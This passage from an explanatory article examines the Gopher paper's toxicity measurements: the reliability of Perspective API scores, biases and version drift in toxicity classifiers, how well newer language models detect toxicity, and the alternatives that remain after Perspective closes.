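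Some caution is warranted because the models with more 4chan text also had more text overall. A model given the same amount of extra clean text would have been a useful control. The models are also small and were trained on at most 26 billion tokens of text. Finally, the advantage depends on someone applying the treatment before release, because the untreated model is the more toxic one.

There may be an alternative to keeping toxic text in the pretraining data or removing it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, let a model read toxic passages during pretraining but did not reward it for predicting them. The model still had to predict the harmless text that followed, which requires some understanding of what came before. It became better at recognising toxic text without producing more of it.

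Filtering seems to work better against specialised knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, yet it learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on everything. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which reports similar success with text related to biological threats, suggests this may be because a model needs precise knowledge to answer a technical question but not to be rude. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results so far.

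### How well newer models recognise toxicity

Small models no longer fail at this kind of task. *ToxiFrench* (2025) tested models on French comments. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, was right 77% of the time when given no examples and 81% when given ten. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had the best result, at 87%, slightly ahead of the larger GPT-4o at 84%. Most of the models overestimated toxicity.

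Some of the improvement comes from training after pretraining. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, instruction-tuned models consistently detected toxic text better than the base models they came from. Rae and colleagues tested only base models.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared eight language models with human labels on social media posts. GPT-5.4-mini agreed most closely with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

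The closest comparison with Gopher is *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026), which tested recent models on CivilComments itself. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 75% of the comments that the crowd had called toxic and 23% of the rest. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a classifier with Gopher's AUC would catch about 60% of the toxic comments at the same false-alarm rate. Sonnet's improvement is modest for five years of progress, although the models were prompted differently. Sonnet was given the raters' question and definitions, while Gopher was given 20 labelled examples.

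Part of the problem is that the newer models use a different threshold for toxicity. The crowd raters called 7.6% of these comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% and Sonnet 27%. The labels are also noisy, since most comments had only four raters and two votes were enough to label a comment toxic.

But the models are plainly wrong in some of these disagreements. Yue found that Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or its variants, and 51% of those that contained four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Replacing "you" with "they" in a set of clearly harmless replies reduced the share Haiku flagged from 28% to 20%.

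All seven language models in the study flagged comments containing "you" as toxic too often. The subgroup test on Gopher could not have revealed this kind of bias, because it compared only comments about different groups of people. The same measures would detect it if researchers treated comments containing "you" as the subgroup.

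## How far the Perspective scores can be trusted

Every toxicity figure for text generated by the Gopher models is a Perspective score, so the classifier's faults affect the results. Rae and colleagues write that they included common metrics partly to draw attention to the metrics' shortcomings, and they don't present them as best practice.

Perspective has an AUC of 0.97, but Rae and colleagues warn that toxicity classifiers can rate harmless text as more toxic just because it mentions a particular identity group.

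The Gopher paper's toxicity experiments weren't designed for a specific application, so it is unclear what a good result would be. A model that responds to toxic prompts with more toxicity would make a poor assistant but might make a better toxicity detector. Perspective scores measure only the text's toxicity, not whether the model should have written it.

The high scores for code matter less. If they reflect the classifier's uncertainty, they inflate the average for the training text and make the models look less toxic by comparison. But code made up only 3% of the training mix, so overrating all of it by 0.3 would raise the average by about 0.009. The gap between the training text and Gopher's unprompted samples is 0.023.

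### Comparison with human raters

Welbl and colleagues compared Perspective with human judgement on machine-written text a few months before the Gopher paper. They tried to make a 1.4B-parameter model trained on C4 less toxic. One method removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training text. Another generated up to four continuations and used a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. A third steered the model's internal activity away from toxicity during generation. They also tried combining the methods.

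At least three people then judged each of 300 continuations from each version. Most continuations had low Perspective scores, so the researchers included extra high-scoring ones and corrected the averages for this.

The results for the untreated model are fairly reassuring, since people were more likely to call its text toxic when the Perspective score was higher. Versions with lower average scores also mostly got lower human ratings. The raters often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so no classifier could have matched them all.

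High Perspective scores became much less reliable after strong detoxification, when most of the continuations rated as likely toxic were false alarms. With the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

The Gopher models were not detoxified, so the results for the untreated model apply better to them. Gopher's samples were also longer than the usual 20 tokens, and Welbl and colleagues found that scores for longer texts tended to be closer to human ratings. The results with the polite dialogue prompt should be trusted less, because a polite prompt is itself a mild form of detoxification and false alarms may make up more of the remaining high scores.

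Dialect is another source of error. Welbl and colleagues prompted the untreated model with tweets and generated 25 continuations for each. By Perspective's scores, at least one continuation was toxic for 72% of tweets in African-American English, compared with 59% of tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found almost no difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 and 0.10. The human figures don't rule out a real difference, because they come from only 100 continuations per dialect and measure average toxicity rather than the worst of 25.

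Reducing the scores also had a cost. The strictest filter removed 78% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. The damage was uneven:

- The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women.
- Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans suffered most, although the original model had predicted it best.
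- Tweets in African-American English suffered more than those in white-aligned English, and the original model was already worse at predicting them.

DeepMind didn't filter MassiveText by Perspective score, so Gopher avoided this damage. But a developer who treated a lower score as the goal could end up with a model that serves some groups worse.

### A classifier that changes over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, so the same text could get a different score afterwards. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RTP in February 2023 and found that the number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way. The number of full sentences in the top toxicity band had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

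HELM, a benchmark that compares language models on many tests, had been running for about six months when the published outputs of 37 models were rescored. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which shifted 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th to 23rd place, although its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

The changes to Perspective didn't affect all text equally. After rescoring, one detoxification method looked more toxic relative to the others and another looked less toxic, so a single correction factor can't convert old scores into new ones.

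Gopher's toxicity scores are hard to compare with those of models in other papers. Welbl and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.44 after non-toxic prompts for a 1.4B model trained on C4, while Rae and colleagues reported 0.37 for another. That gap is almost as large as the biggest drop between neighbouring sizes in the Gopher family. The studies differed in sample length and training, and possibly in the version of the classifier, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed.

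Comparisons between model sizes are safer. If DeepMind scored all six models with the same version of Perspective, the retraining of Perspective can't explain the differences between them. But the paper doesn't give scoring dates, and its two sets of unprompted figures don't match, possibly because the researchers scored some samples at different times.

Rae and colleagues write that they obtained Perspective scores for both prompts and continuations, which suggests that they rescored the RTP prompts. If they instead reused the 2020 scores, the comparison between model sizes would still be fair, because every model got the same prompts. But the finding that continuations are less toxic than their prompts would be weaker, because some of that gap could come from a newer version of Perspective that gives lower scores.

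Grouping prompts by score also weakens that finding, because a high-scoring band includes some prompts that the classifier overrated along with those that really are toxic. The models' continuations aren't selected for high scores, so they would tend to score lower even if they were just as toxic as the prompts.

DeepMind doesn't appear to have released Gopher's samples, apart from a few printed examples, so outsiders can't rescore them. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to assume that scores for unreleased text are out of date and can't safely be compared with new ones.

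### What the score leaves out

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. They argue that Perspective was never fit for its central role in research.

One complaint about Perspective is that it scores short texts without context. "Yes, all of them" is harmless after a question about library books but hateful after a question about which immigrants are criminals. The Gopher scores leave out the prompt, so they miss this kind of toxicity. Larger models follow a prompt more closely and may produce more such toxicity, in which case the scores understate how much toxicity rises with model size.

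Hartmann and colleagues also found that Perspective's definition of toxicity doesn't match the instructions given to its raters. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, but the instructions let raters call a comment toxic on either ground. Some text with a high score may therefore be merely rude. The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media when toxic posts were removed from their feeds.

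They also dispute the usual reading of the score as the share of people who would find a text toxic. They point to a 2017 document in which Jigsaw describes normalising the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. If a score s is accurate for such a dataset, the probability that a text is toxic in a setting where a share π of texts are toxic is

$$p = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}$$

In a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.8 then has about a 26% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.5 has an 8% chance. Later versions of Perspective may have worked differently. Few unprompted Gopher texts scored above 0.5, and if this reading is right, many of those were probably not toxic.

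The high AUC doesn't settle these doubts. Hartmann and colleagues note that toxicity benchmarks usually get their labels from the same annotation scheme as Perspective's training data, so a good result shows that the classifier reproduces the scheme, not that the scheme captures toxicity. CivilComments has this problem too, so both halves of the Gopher analysis, on writing toxic text and on recognising it, depend on the same idea of toxicity.

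Perspective also had an undocumented limit of scoring only the first 501 characters of a text. This probably had little effect on Gopher's scores, because 100 tokens of English are usually fewer than 500 characters.

Some of these criticisms would apply to any classifier of the period. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, including its own finding that early versions rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. They don't take this documentation as evidence that Perspective was worse than closed alternatives. In one test on real social media posts, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly but still outperformed academic models.

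### Could these errors create the size trend?

Even with a single version of the classifier, errors that depend on topic or style could distort the comparison between model sizes, because the six models write differently.

Some RTP prompts probably got high toxicity scores just because they named a social group. A large model tends to stay on topic and mention the group again, which raises its score, while a 44M model soon drifts off topic. Toxicity would then seem to rise with model size even if neither model's output was hostile.

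To see how large this effect might be, suppose that 10% of the prompts in a band are harmless mentions of this kind and that repeating the group's name adds 0.3 to the score. If the large model repeats it 60% of the time and the small one 20%, the gap between their averages grows by

$$0.1 \times (0.6-0.2) \times 0.3 = 0.012$$

An error of that size would slightly exaggerate a real trend but couldn't produce a large one. The error would matter more if harmless mentions were much more common, and nobody has published a count for the prompts DeepMind used.

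Other errors have the opposite effect. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge instead of openly abusive words. Writing a veiled insult takes more skill than repeating a slur, so larger models may do it more often. This could explain part of the plateau near 7.1B, if Gopher's extra ability leads it to produce more hostility that Perspective doesn't detect. There is no direct evidence for this.

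Askell and colleagues found a similar result with a different classifier, which makes it less likely that the trend comes from a quirk of Perspective. However, different classifiers can make the same mistakes. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets released by Jigsaw, which develops Perspective.

Perspective's scores may be less reliable for the comparison with the C4 model than for the comparison by size. Welbl and colleagues mention that C4's makers filtered it using a list of keywords that included insults, vulgar terms and slurs. A model trained on C4 would therefore have seen fewer of the words that Perspective most easily recognises, and the difference in hostility may be smaller than its low scores suggest.

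Human ratings of a few hundred continuations per model would have been a good check on the Perspective scores. Welbl and colleagues had shown that such a study was feasible, but Rae and colleagues relied on the classifier alone.

### The closure and what developers use now

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close on 31 December 2026 because AI capabilities have evolved, there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and Jigsaw is moving on to new challenges. Jigsaw won't help users migrate to another service.

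Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RTP and CivilComments, and published the results. Researchers will still be able to look up how a late version of Perspective rated the RTP prompts, but they won't be able to score new continuations of those prompts, so they can't repeat the Gopher experiment with the original measure.

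Google now reports quite different tests for its own models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes automated tests of whether the model's output breaks safety policies, which cover hate speech, harassment and other harms such as dangerous instructions. Specialist teams also try to provoke harmful output by hand. Google says in its *AI Responsibility Update* (2025) that it uses AI "autoraters" to speed up evaluation and labelling.

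The model card gives only changes from the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For text safety, the change is −10.4%, which apparently means fewer violations. The card doesn't report how often either model writes something hateful, and it states that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* uses the same format.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a test of whether the model refuses to help with serious crimes. That measures a different kind of harm, since a model could refuse every such request and still insult the person asking. Google DeepMind's card does include a separate score for the tone of refusals.

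Hartmann and colleagues find problems with each of the options available to researchers outside these companies. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed set of thirteen categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights are public, let users write their own definition of harmful text. This makes it easier to match the measure to the application, but two studies can use the same model with different definitions and get results that aren't comparable.

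Using a general-purpose language model as the judge doesn't avoid bias either, as Yue's finding about harmless comments containing "you" shows. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with public weights. They ask researchers who use a language model instead to publish its settings and instructions.
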